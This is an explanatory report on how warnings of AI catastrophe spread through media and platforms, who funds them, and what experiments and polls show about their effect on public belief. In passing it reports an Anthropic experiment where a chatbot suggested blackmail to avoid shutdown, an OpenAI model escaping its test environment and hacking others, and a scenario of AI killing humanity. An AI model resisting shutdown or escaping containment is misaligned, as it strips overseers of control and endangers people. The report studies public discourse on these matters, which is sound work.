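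Stories about AI catastrophe often pass from a researcher to the press, then to a platform and then to the public, though a researcher can also post first and the press can report it later. *Manufacturing Pessimism* describes how newsrooms favour stories that are negative, large in scale and unexpected. A warning of human extinction is negative and large in scale, and it can also be unexpected if the person giving it works for a company that builds AI. Ranking algorithms then often favour the same stories because people engage with them.

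The amplification framework can help trace how a warning about AI spread, but it can't show whether the public ended up too frightened, because there is no agreed estimate of the risk to compare their fear with. The word "amplification" might wrongly suggest that there is one.

### AI 2027, from scenario to film

On 3 April 2025, a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and four co-authors. In the scenario, companies use AI to speed up AI research until their systems are far cleverer than people and no longer share their goals. It has two endings. If the leading company races ahead, AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and drones kill the survivors, so there is no restart. If the company slows down, humanity survives, but a small group of people holds enormous power.

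Policymakers and journalists noticed the scenario early. Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for the *New York Times*, and JD Vance, the American vice president, said he had read the scenario, according to 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives advice on careers tackling the world's biggest problems, released a video version on YouTube on 9 July, Floyd's *We're not ready for superintelligence* (2025).

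The makers had expected the video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. By 24 December it had 8.9 million, according to *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025). It had passed 10 million by 10 March 2026, when *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026) announced a film about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Messinger and Floyd said they felt their earlier videos had been "circling around the central message".

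The video added a presenter with acting experience, cinematic lighting and an emotional ending. Under Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd's announcement of the channel, one person who had already read the scenario commented that the video affected them more strongly than the text had. Messinger thought the story format helped keep people watching, and called repeated testing of titles and thumbnails "crucial".

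The wording also became a little firmer. The written scenario uses "We predict that" to introduce its claim that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact than the Industrial Revolution. In Coconote's *AI 2027 Scenario Overview*, a machine transcript of the video, the narrator states the claim before attributing it to the report, which he calls "thoroughly researched". The title of the BBC World Service's own video, "AI2027: Is this how AI might destroy humanity?", mentions only the worse of the two endings.

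People watched the video for a total of 1.4 million hours, an average of about nine and a half minutes per view, or 29 percent of its length. Some watched to the end and others left within seconds, but a typical viewer probably saw the build-up and stopped before the choice between two endings.

### "Something Big Is Happening"

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing assistant, published a 5,000-word essay called "Something Big Is Happening". Fortune reprinted it on 11 February as *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). In it, Shumer compared the moment to February 2020, when few people in America were taking the new coronavirus seriously. He thought the world was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something bigger. The essay was mainly about how quickly AI might take over people's work. The story was "individually threatening", to use a term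 from the scholars Chubb and colleagues interviewed, but the comparison with a pandemic gave it the scale of a catastrophe.

Shumer posted the essay on X on 10 February, and it had more than 20 million views within a day and 65 million after two, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*. Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* gives a later figure of more than 80 million. Large accounts and established outlets helped spread it. vibecodehq's *Matt Shumer's 'Something Big Is Happening' Went Viral* reports that the conservative commentator Matt Walsh shared the essay and the *Washington Post* columnist Megan McArdle wrote about it.

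Even the title changed as the essay spread. An interview with Shumer, copied in QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), calls the essay "Something Big Is Coming", which turns a claim about the present into a prophecy. Bloola's *Something Big Is Happening* (2026), a short summary on a company blog, has the heading "The Day the Water Rose", which turns an image Shumer uses only in passing into the story of a flood on a particular day.

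Shumer told the television channel CNBC that his "core message" was that people should start using AI at work, but a reader who remembered only the pandemic comparison would hardly guess that. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed that AI could now do long, complex tasks quickly but called the tone of Shumer's essay irresponsible. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objected to the pandemic comparison because a virus spreads whatever institutions do, whereas companies have to buy AI, regulators can restrict it and courts can decide who is liable for its mistakes. This is a good objection to Shumer's timetable but a weaker one to the claim that AI can already do the work.

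### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) describes his seven posts, in which he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends.

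The thread had nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. It had more than 115 million by the next day, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) appeared, and 169 million by 13 September, when paddo wrote about it. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI over similar concerns in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views.

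The argument was not new, and Coxon agreed that he had revealed no secrets. Gizmodo was "gobsmacked" by the reaction to what it called "not-at-all breaking news". Something other than the content must explain most of the difference.

In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon said he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community. They had an audience and quickly spread his posts. Two current Anthropic employees backed parts of his account. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10 percent "within the next decade", according to Fortune (2026).

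Lichtenberg adds that the public has become much angrier with the AI industry since Leike left, largely because of data centres. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77 percent of respondents worried about higher electricity prices. Someone could share a post about extinction because they already dislike AI companies, without having thought much about superintelligence.

The other explanation he offers is an *availability cascade*, a term from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. An accident of timing or an early share from a large account could start a cascade, whether the claim is true or false. A cascade might therefore explain how Coxon's warning overtook Leike's without being better founded.

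The sharing model is consistent with both of these explanations, and X's public view counts don't show which is closer to the truth. If Leike's post had an R of 0.5, Coxon's would have needed an R of about 0.98 to get 28 times as many views, assuming both started from the same number of posts and got the same number of views per share. With the same R as Leike's, Coxon's would have needed to start from 28 times as many posts.

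### What happened to Coxon's warning

The warning became simpler as others repeated it. Supporters and critics called Coxon a whistleblower, a label he rejects. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat its competitors. Both details would matter to anyone who took his resignation as an insider's report of wrongdoing. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he was concerned the pressure to win the race would lead companies to cut corners.

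Small changes in wording can shift the date of a predicted catastrophe. Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to about 2036, but paddo's summary puts his estimate at more than 10 percent "this decade", which ends four years from now. Hubinger had also stressed that current models pose relatively little risk and that he was worried about future systems that could improve themselves. The musician Sheryl Crow, in an Instagram post about Coxon's warning, wrote that AI could "eliminate us in order to continue". Her wording gave AI a motive, self-preservation, that is absent from the widely quoted lines of the thread.

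SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* reports that the researcher resigned over *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI automatically improves its own abilities. This technical reason was among the hardest parts of the story to pass on because, unlike "AI could kill us all", it needs explaining.

Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not answered the most important question, which was what people should do. In interviews, Coxon did suggest that companies coordinate and perhaps pause work on improving their models, but these suggestions are mostly for companies and leave a worried reader with little to do except share the post.

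### The political response

Politicians responded within two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, called the risk "scary as hell". On the talk show *The View*, he recalled that Elon Musk had once told him the odds of AI destroying humanity were 10 to 20 percent. Cruz's remarks then became news, as the risk framework predicts. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the House, called the thread "exhibit number 739" for the AI Kill Switch Bill, which he already supported. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty.

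*Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) credits the thread with bringing together three senators from opposite ends of the debate, who by 12 September were supporting the same piece of legislation. The thread probably made it easier for them to speak, but they also had other reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed security incidents over the summer, and in July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Lieu made much the same point with his joke about exhibit 739.

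Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and heads of rival companies joined him in calling for slower development. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. President Trump said the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering".

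### What a view count leaves out

X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, even if they don't read it, and it can count the same person more than once. Om Malik wrote on his blog that Shumer's essay had more than 75 million views but that very few people had read the whole thing, and that he needed about a dozen attempts to finish it himself (om.co's *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026)).

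Writers often overstate what view counts show. Pavón says people had "read" Shumer's essay over 70 million times, and Big Questions' podcast introduction, *Something Big Is Happening*, uses the word "downloaded". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) says Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million "people" overnight. Lichtenberg writes that over 100 million accounts are "telling us" that the subject has become acceptable, as though everyone who saw the thread had endorsed it.

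View counts for the same post can differ between sources. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg reports that Sharma's post got roughly one million views in 48 hours, while The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* reports more than seven million. The counts may have been taken at different times. Coxon got about 24 times as many views as Sharma by the larger count, or about 169 times as many by the smaller.

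None of these figures covers a restart story. Shumer and Coxon each published one original with a public counter, which made their reach easy to follow. People have copied MonkeyUser's comic to other sites under another name, and the theory that an ancient AI built the pyramids spreads between short videos, forums and blogs. Measuring the theory's audience would mean finding the copies and deciding which retellings count. The huge numbers for warnings about future AI can't be used instead, since someone can believe Coxon and find the ancient AI theory ridiculous.

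### Who makes these stories, and who pays

Charities now pay for some of the most popular videos about AI catastrophe. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes how ControlAI, a British non-profit, pays established YouTube presenters to cover the subject. The videos on ControlAI's own channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* sponsored by ControlAI got 1.8 million. A large account can greatly increase a video's audience, though the presenters are probably also better at making videos.

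The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, had funded 30 media projects by April 2026. According to its application form, it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* requires creators to disclose the funding. In September 2026 it was giving priority to the industry's race to replace people, incidents involving advanced AI, and scenarios in which people lose control. Creators who wanted the money therefore had a reason to choose frightening subjects, even if nobody told them what to say.

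80,000 Hours spent about $160,000 on the AI 2027 video, including staff time. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* offers creators a paid three-month course. It advertises the idea as "attention arbitrage" and claims that each dollar spent on such videos buys about 120 minutes of viewing. Viewing time doesn't show whether people understood the argument or did anything afterwards.

Creators also learn what attracts an audience. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience in Berkeley that one of his videos initially flopped with the word "blackmail" in its title. The word referred to an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Spartz replaced it with "murder", based on a detail deep in the company's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The new title made that detail sound like the paper's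 main result. He has since moved towards fictional accounts of AI takeovers because stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

Not all paid creators share the funders' fears. Hank Green, one of *SciShow*'s presenters, made the sponsored episode but said he leans towards thinking it's silly to believe AI would kill everyone. Other videos these groups support explain how fast AI is improving or report on how existing systems behave, without predicting a catastrophe.

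Supporters of the industry pay influencers too. *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* describes an Instagram video in which a lifestyle influencer told her 1.4 million followers that America needed to invest in its own AI. She labelled it an advertisement but didn't say who had paid for it. The payer was Build American AI, a group tied to a $100 million political fund backed by technology executives.

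David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising President Trump on AI, has blamed the public's distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors, according to Fortune (2025). He cited the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped the organisations and their funders. The funding is real, and much of it comes from donors connected to effective altruism. But it cannot account for all of the distrust, because some people oppose data centres over their electricity bills rather than a fear of extinction.

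### Is the warning an advertisement?

Some sceptics see the talk of doom as a way to sell AI. If a company's staff say its product might soon be powerful enough to end the world, customers and investors may conclude that it is worth a lot of money. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned, so the suspicion was easy to understand.

Coxon wrote that the warning was "not a marketing stunt", and told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. That is good evidence about his motives, but the publicity may still have helped Anthropic, because a sincere warning can make a product look just as powerful as a cynical one.

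The charge fits Shumer better than Coxon. He sells an AI product, and he concluded from his own alarming essay that people should use AI more. It fits MIRI very badly, because Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the companies' most ambitious work. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Campaigners with no AI to sell have also raised concerns, including the American consumer group Public Citizen in its statement *Concerns over AI Corporations' Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*.

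Another version of the charge is that companies want to frighten governments into passing rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Sacks accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of pursuing "regulatory capture" through "fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Clark and Amodei believed what they were saying. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator, also thinks Anthropic's staff are sincere, but considers the company hypocritical for continuing to build what they fear.

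The companies and the campaigners do have ties. Anthropic's early investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who are also major donors to AI safety groups. Kokotajlo denies that campaigners raise the alarm to help AI companies, though he sees "a real risk" that many campaigners are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. An expensive licence might protect the biggest companies by keeping out smaller rivals, but the pause that Sanders proposed would stop the leading companies as well.

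## What exposure to these stories does to beliefs

Many people who watch a video about an AI takeover were already worried, so view counts don't measure whether it changed anyone's mind. Researchers can separate a story's effect from the kind of audience it attracts by choosing at random who sees it and comparing those people with others who saw something else. The few experiments of this kind suggest that a single sitting with warnings about AI catastrophe makes people slightly more likely to think AI could cause one. Researchers know little about whether the change lasts.

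### Do warnings of extinction distract people from present harms?

The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that talk of AI destroying humanity draws concern away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation. The 2023 editorial in *Nature* that Price disputed made this argument, as did Alex Hanna and Emily Bender in *Scientific American* that year. Some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies.

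Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

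In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up several things, since someone can think AI is capable of causing a catastrophe but unlikely to do so. In the second experiment, they therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened. In the third, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

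| Effect of the existential headlines on | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made existential harm seem slightly more possible. The average rating rose by 0.28, equivalent to roughly one person in four moving up one point while everyone else gave the same answer as before.

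The only sign of distraction is in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less (−0.42). This looks like a fluke. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the result just missed the threshold. In Study 3, which had more participants, the estimate was slightly positive and not clearly different from zero.

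Of the figures in the table, only the two for existential harm and the +0.18 for immediate harm in Study 1 passed the corrected threshold. The immediate-harm result is the opposite of distraction, because reading about extinction also made people think AI more capable of immediate harm. The effect was smaller in Study 3, so it may be partly due to chance.

Participants in Study 3 rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. The University of Zurich's announcement, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, presents this as a fact about what "most people" fear. That goes too far, because the participants came from Prolific, a paid survey website, and the researchers balanced the samples only for gender and ideology. Hoes was more careful in the same announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically"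 come at the expense of present ones.

Participants gave existential and immediate harms about the same score for impact. Taken literally, these scores mean they thought human extinction would matter about as much as biased software. They may have given high scores to anything that sounded bad, which would leave little room on a ten-point scale to rate extinction higher.

### Why the dispute continues

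The experiments tested what individuals worry about, and a person can be very worried about both extinction and biased hiring software. But newspapers, parliaments and charities have limited space, time and money, so what they devote to one problem is unavailable for the other. Warnings of extinction could therefore crowd out present harms at these institutions even if no reader became less concerned about those harms.

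These stories could distract from the harm AI already does, or help to address it by attracting money and officials to AI policy in general. Events in the autumn of 2023 can be cited for either view. Britain held an international summit at Bletchley Park on the dangers of the most advanced AI, and more than 100 organisations, including trade unions, complained that it had sidelined the people AI was already affecting. In the same week, President Biden signed an executive order that dealt with both the most powerful models and discrimination by existing ones.

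Researchers could not tell whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms just by counting articles, grants or laws. Suppose a newspaper goes from 100 articles a month on present harms and 10 on extinction to 150 and 100. Present harms have gained 50 articles, but their share of the coverage has fallen from 91 percent to 60. People who think the warnings are a distraction can cite the lower share, and people who disagree can cite the extra articles. Researchers would have to estimate how much coverage present harms would have received without the warnings, which is hard because interest in every aspect of AI surged after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

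### Reading several pages of warnings

Another experiment used longer texts than headlines. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave some of their American participants a "Doomsday" packet of seven or eight pages. It contained extracts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on the blackmail experiment that Drew Spartz made into a video. Participants answered questions before and after reading. After the researchers excluded anyone who had studied computer science or failed a comprehension test, 97 readers remained.

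After reading, these people thought AI's effect on society was less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. The result for loss of human control was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues reached these verdicts with *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there was a change / probability of the data if there was no change

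A Bayes factor above 3 counted as moderate evidence of a change, above 10 as strong evidence, and between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive. The factor was about 37 for confidence in safety testing and 0.68 for views on losing control. Someone who initially thought a change and no change equally likely should now be about 97 percent sure that confidence in safety testing changed and about 41 percent sure that views on losing control did.

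For AI's effect on society, the factor was 147,324, which is very strong evidence that opinions changed. The change itself was modest, with the average answer falling by 0.40 on a five-point scale.

A Bayes factor also can't show what caused a change. When researchers compare the same people before and after reading, the reading is only one possible cause. People may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, or the second questionnaire may differ from the first.

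Before reading the packet, participants judged mild statements about control, such as that people may become too reliant on AI. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. People agree less readily with stronger statements, so agreement could have fallen even if the packet made participants more worried.

Hou and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether it matters if writers describe AI as though it were human, so they gave four other groups neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems and asked them the same two sets of questions.

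| Average change after reading | Doomsday packet | Four neutral packets |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Safety testing works | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.29 to −0.75 |

Agreement about losing control fell in every group, which suggests that the harder questions caused most of the drop. It fell least among the people who had read the warnings, so the warnings probably left them more worried about losing control than they would otherwise have been. Hou and colleagues did not test this difference formally. Reading an explanation of how Netflix chooses films may also reassure people, which would make the warnings' effect look larger than it is. The same comparison supports the first two results well.

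Although the packet can apparently make readers think worse of AI, it did not seem to change whom they blamed when AI caused harm. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility in everyday cases, such as a restaurant chatbot giving wrong information about allergies. There was moderate evidence that the rankings of users and developers did not change.

In the main experiment, readers of a text in which a model "thinks" and "decides" ended up with much the same opinions as readers of a version without such words. If that holds more widely, describing AI in less human terms might do little to reduce fear of it. Hou and colleagues also report that readers of the Doomsday packet described a chatbot in more human terms afterwards, but that result is unreliable. They call a Bayes factor of 2.671 "strong evidence", although it is inconclusive by their own scale, and the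 number may be a misprint.

### Who changes their mind

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then discussed the book for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised objections, and took questions. The two men surveyed the audience before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, rose from 50 to 70 percent.

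Much of the apparent size of that shift comes from the form of the question. People chose between seven ranges, and the median answer moved from "40–60%" to the next range up. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 29 moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed where they were. The question also asked them to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, so the 70 percent isn't a forecast of what will happen.

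| Had heard the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved most, as expected if the talk gave them arguments that were new to them. They also became more confident in their answers. None of the ten self-described experts moved up and two moved down, but two is far too few to show that expertise makes people more sceptical. The survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so people shaken by the talk might have been more inclined to say they had known little beforehand.

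The audience was very different from the general public. They had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title, and 93 percent already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys. Soares co-wrote both the book and the paper, and people who have just listened to an author may feel some pressure to agree, even anonymously. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of the change came from the arguments.

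AI specialists' beliefs have proved harder to change. In Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 111 people with training or experience in machine learning rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Each then read one of four texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three were warnings: Stuart Russell's explanation of why advanced AI might be hard to control, an essay by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies in general, and a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither superintelligence nor extinction.

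Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not enough to rule out chance. Participants found Russell's measured explanation the most convincing. One participant complained that a reading had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Field thinks the experts' views resisted change because they were part of a wider outlook in which AI is either a tool people can control or an agent they can't. That may be right, but only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, or about 22 for each text. An effect the size of the one Hoes and Gilardi found would be easy to miss in groups that small.

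Prior familiarity can't fully explain the difference from the Harvard audience. Most of Field's experts knew a lot about machine learning, but they too knew little about the case for extinction. For example, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The book's argument depends on this idea, which is that machines with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and gain power. However, the experts had read a short passage alone instead of spending an hour with its author, and unlike the Harvard audience, they had not come to hear about the subject.

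### Making the danger feel real

People who want the public to take these risks seriously have tried presenting them as more vivid, closer in time or more personal. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI policy, recommend talking about nearer harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that people can't connect talk of extinction to their own lives, and that people avoid thinking about death anyway.

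In the summer of 2026, the consultancy Engagious tested messages on groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds. In the first, the script quoted Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to justify fear of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second, Engagious replaced the quotes with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

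A real event could plausibly persuade people better than a famous name does. But the two rounds involved different groups at different times, and Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It doesn't report the number of participants. After hearing about Hugging Face, people brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*. They may have done so because the new script mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, rather than because films had prepared them for the story.

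Giving an earlier date for a danger from AI seems to have less effect than one might expect. In March 2024 Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, told some people that experts expected job-threatening AI by 2026, others by 2030 and others by 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, those given the early dates were not significantly more alarmed. The experiment was about jobs, and a date for the end of the world might have more effect. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the "2027" in the title of *AI 2027* contributed much to its persuasiveness.

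A story can also make a danger feel closer without changing what people think should be done. In two experiments reported in *The As-If Machine* (2026), one about science funding and the other about satellites, people worked with an AI on a story that placed them in a future shaped by a long-term risk. In both, the risk felt closer to them than to people who read an expert's account, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. The effect on their attitudes was less reliable. The researchers point out that science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites, and that people's views on it were more closely tied to their politics. Stories about AI could also have less effect on attitudes as the parties take sides, since a story has less influence over people who have already made up their minds.

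Stories about AI may also affect beliefs about other things. ScienceBlog reports experiments in which 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States imagined a future where AI either destroyed more jobs than it created or the reverse. Those who imagined job losses reported less trust in democratic institutions and less willingness to take part in political decisions about AI. Both groups read a prediction, so some of the difference in trust may come from the hopeful version raising it.

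An older experiment on framing AI as a catastrophe has the same problem. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021) compared a "social progress" frame with a "Pandora's box" frame, named after the Greek myth in which a woman opens a container and releases every evil into the world. People supported AI more after the first frame than after the second, which shows that framing matters, but not whether the Pandora's box frame lowered support or the social progress frame raised it. Pictures of menacing AIs from films made no difference to people's opinions.

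### What disaster films did

Unlike headlines, films tell a whole story, and researchers have studied their effects for decades. The closest parallel to a video about AI ending the world may be *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which the climate collapses within days and a new ice age buries the northern half of the planet. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans around the time of its release and found that people who had seen the film were more worried about global warming than people who hadn't, thought it more likely to affect the country, and gave it a higher priority. However, people who were already worried may have been more likely to see the film. Only about a tenth of American adults saw it, so it could have changed its viewers' beliefs without noticeably changing national opinion.

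In Britain, Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned people before and after they watched the film. Afterwards, viewers were more concerned about climate change but less likely to believe that it would cause extreme events. They had trouble telling the science from the fiction, and some may have become suspicious of both. An AI film could have the same mixed result. A viewer who finds the microscopic factories in Sable's story ridiculous might end up worried about AI in general but more confident that it will never kill everyone.

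The effects of a film can also fade within months. *The Age of Stupid* (2009) is set in 2055, when a lone archivist in a ruined world looks through old footage, asking why people didn't save themselves. It resembles a restart story, except that the survivor remembers everything and civilisation doesn't begin again. Rachel Howell found that after watching it, viewers were more concerned about climate change, more motivated to act and more convinced that they could make a difference. When she asked again 10 to 14 weeks later, these effects had not lasted. None of the studies of AI warnings described above has reported such a long follow-up.

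People frightened by the same story can still favour the remedies they believed in before. About 100 million people watched *The Day After* (1983), an American television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Both supporters and opponents of nuclear disarmament expected it to change public opinion. William Adams and colleagues polled people just before and just after the broadcast and found little change in their views on defence policy. Ronald Reagan, who had seen the film a few weeks before the broadcast, wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed" and that America had to do all it could to have a deterrent, which was already his policy.

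There is much less evidence about science fiction and AI. Paul Brewer and colleagues surveyed the same people more than once and found that watching science fiction was associated with changes in support for AI only under certain conditions. This is better than a single survey because it tracks opinions over time, but viewers chose what to watch, so their viewing may not have caused the changes. A 2026 review in Hungarian, *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, likewise concludes that the effects are complex and depend heavily on context.

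### What nobody seems to have tested

No published experiment appears to have compared a restart ending with an extinction ending. A simple way to do so would be to have two groups read the same story about an AI takeover, with a few survivors in the last paragraph of one version and none in the other. Survivors might make the story less frightening, or easier to believe. Schubert and colleagues' work suggests that the ending would matter little unless the story also drew attention to the future that extinction would destroy.

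Such an experiment would need a lot of people. A common rule of thumb for the number in each group is

*n* ≈ 16 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

Answers on a five-point scale often have a standard deviation of about 1.2, as most of those in Field's survey did. With that spread, a study would need roughly 370 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 points, about what Hoes and Gilardi found between warnings and no warnings. Two endings of one story would probably produce a smaller difference. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points, the study would need about 2,300 people in each group.

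Repeated exposure is another gap in the research, and probably a more important one. People see these stories in a feed, a few seconds at a time, over months, whereas every experiment on AI described here involved one sitting. Each post may have less effect than the one before, so it would be wrong to multiply a small effect by the number of posts someone sees. Under Moussaïd and colleagues' formula for opinions about triclosan, someone who starts at 0.5 and keeps hearing messages that are 80 percent negative would move to about 0.64, then 0.71, then 0.75, and would never pass 0.8. The formula may not apply to AI, and it ignores forgetting, which would pull people back between posts.

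Comparing heavy and light users of social media would not show whether these stories change beliefs either. Platforms show more posts about AI doom to people who linger over them, so the fear may come before the exposure. Researchers could avoid this problem by adding warnings about AI to some volunteers' feeds for a month, removing them from others', and asking both groups a few months later what they believe.

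## What surveys say about how many people are afraid

In polls from 2026, the share of people who fear that AI could wipe out humanity ranges from about one in ten to nearly three in four, mostly because the polls asked different questions.

The highest figure, 73 percent, is from the Quinnipiac University Poll in September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll that the London firm Public First ran the same month for the news organisation Politico. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports on an October survey with the *Washington Post* and Ipsos. The Argument, an American political magazine, polled registered voters in early summer. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports the lowest figures, from a survey of nine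 Western countries.

| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
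| ABC News | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 US adults | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% high |
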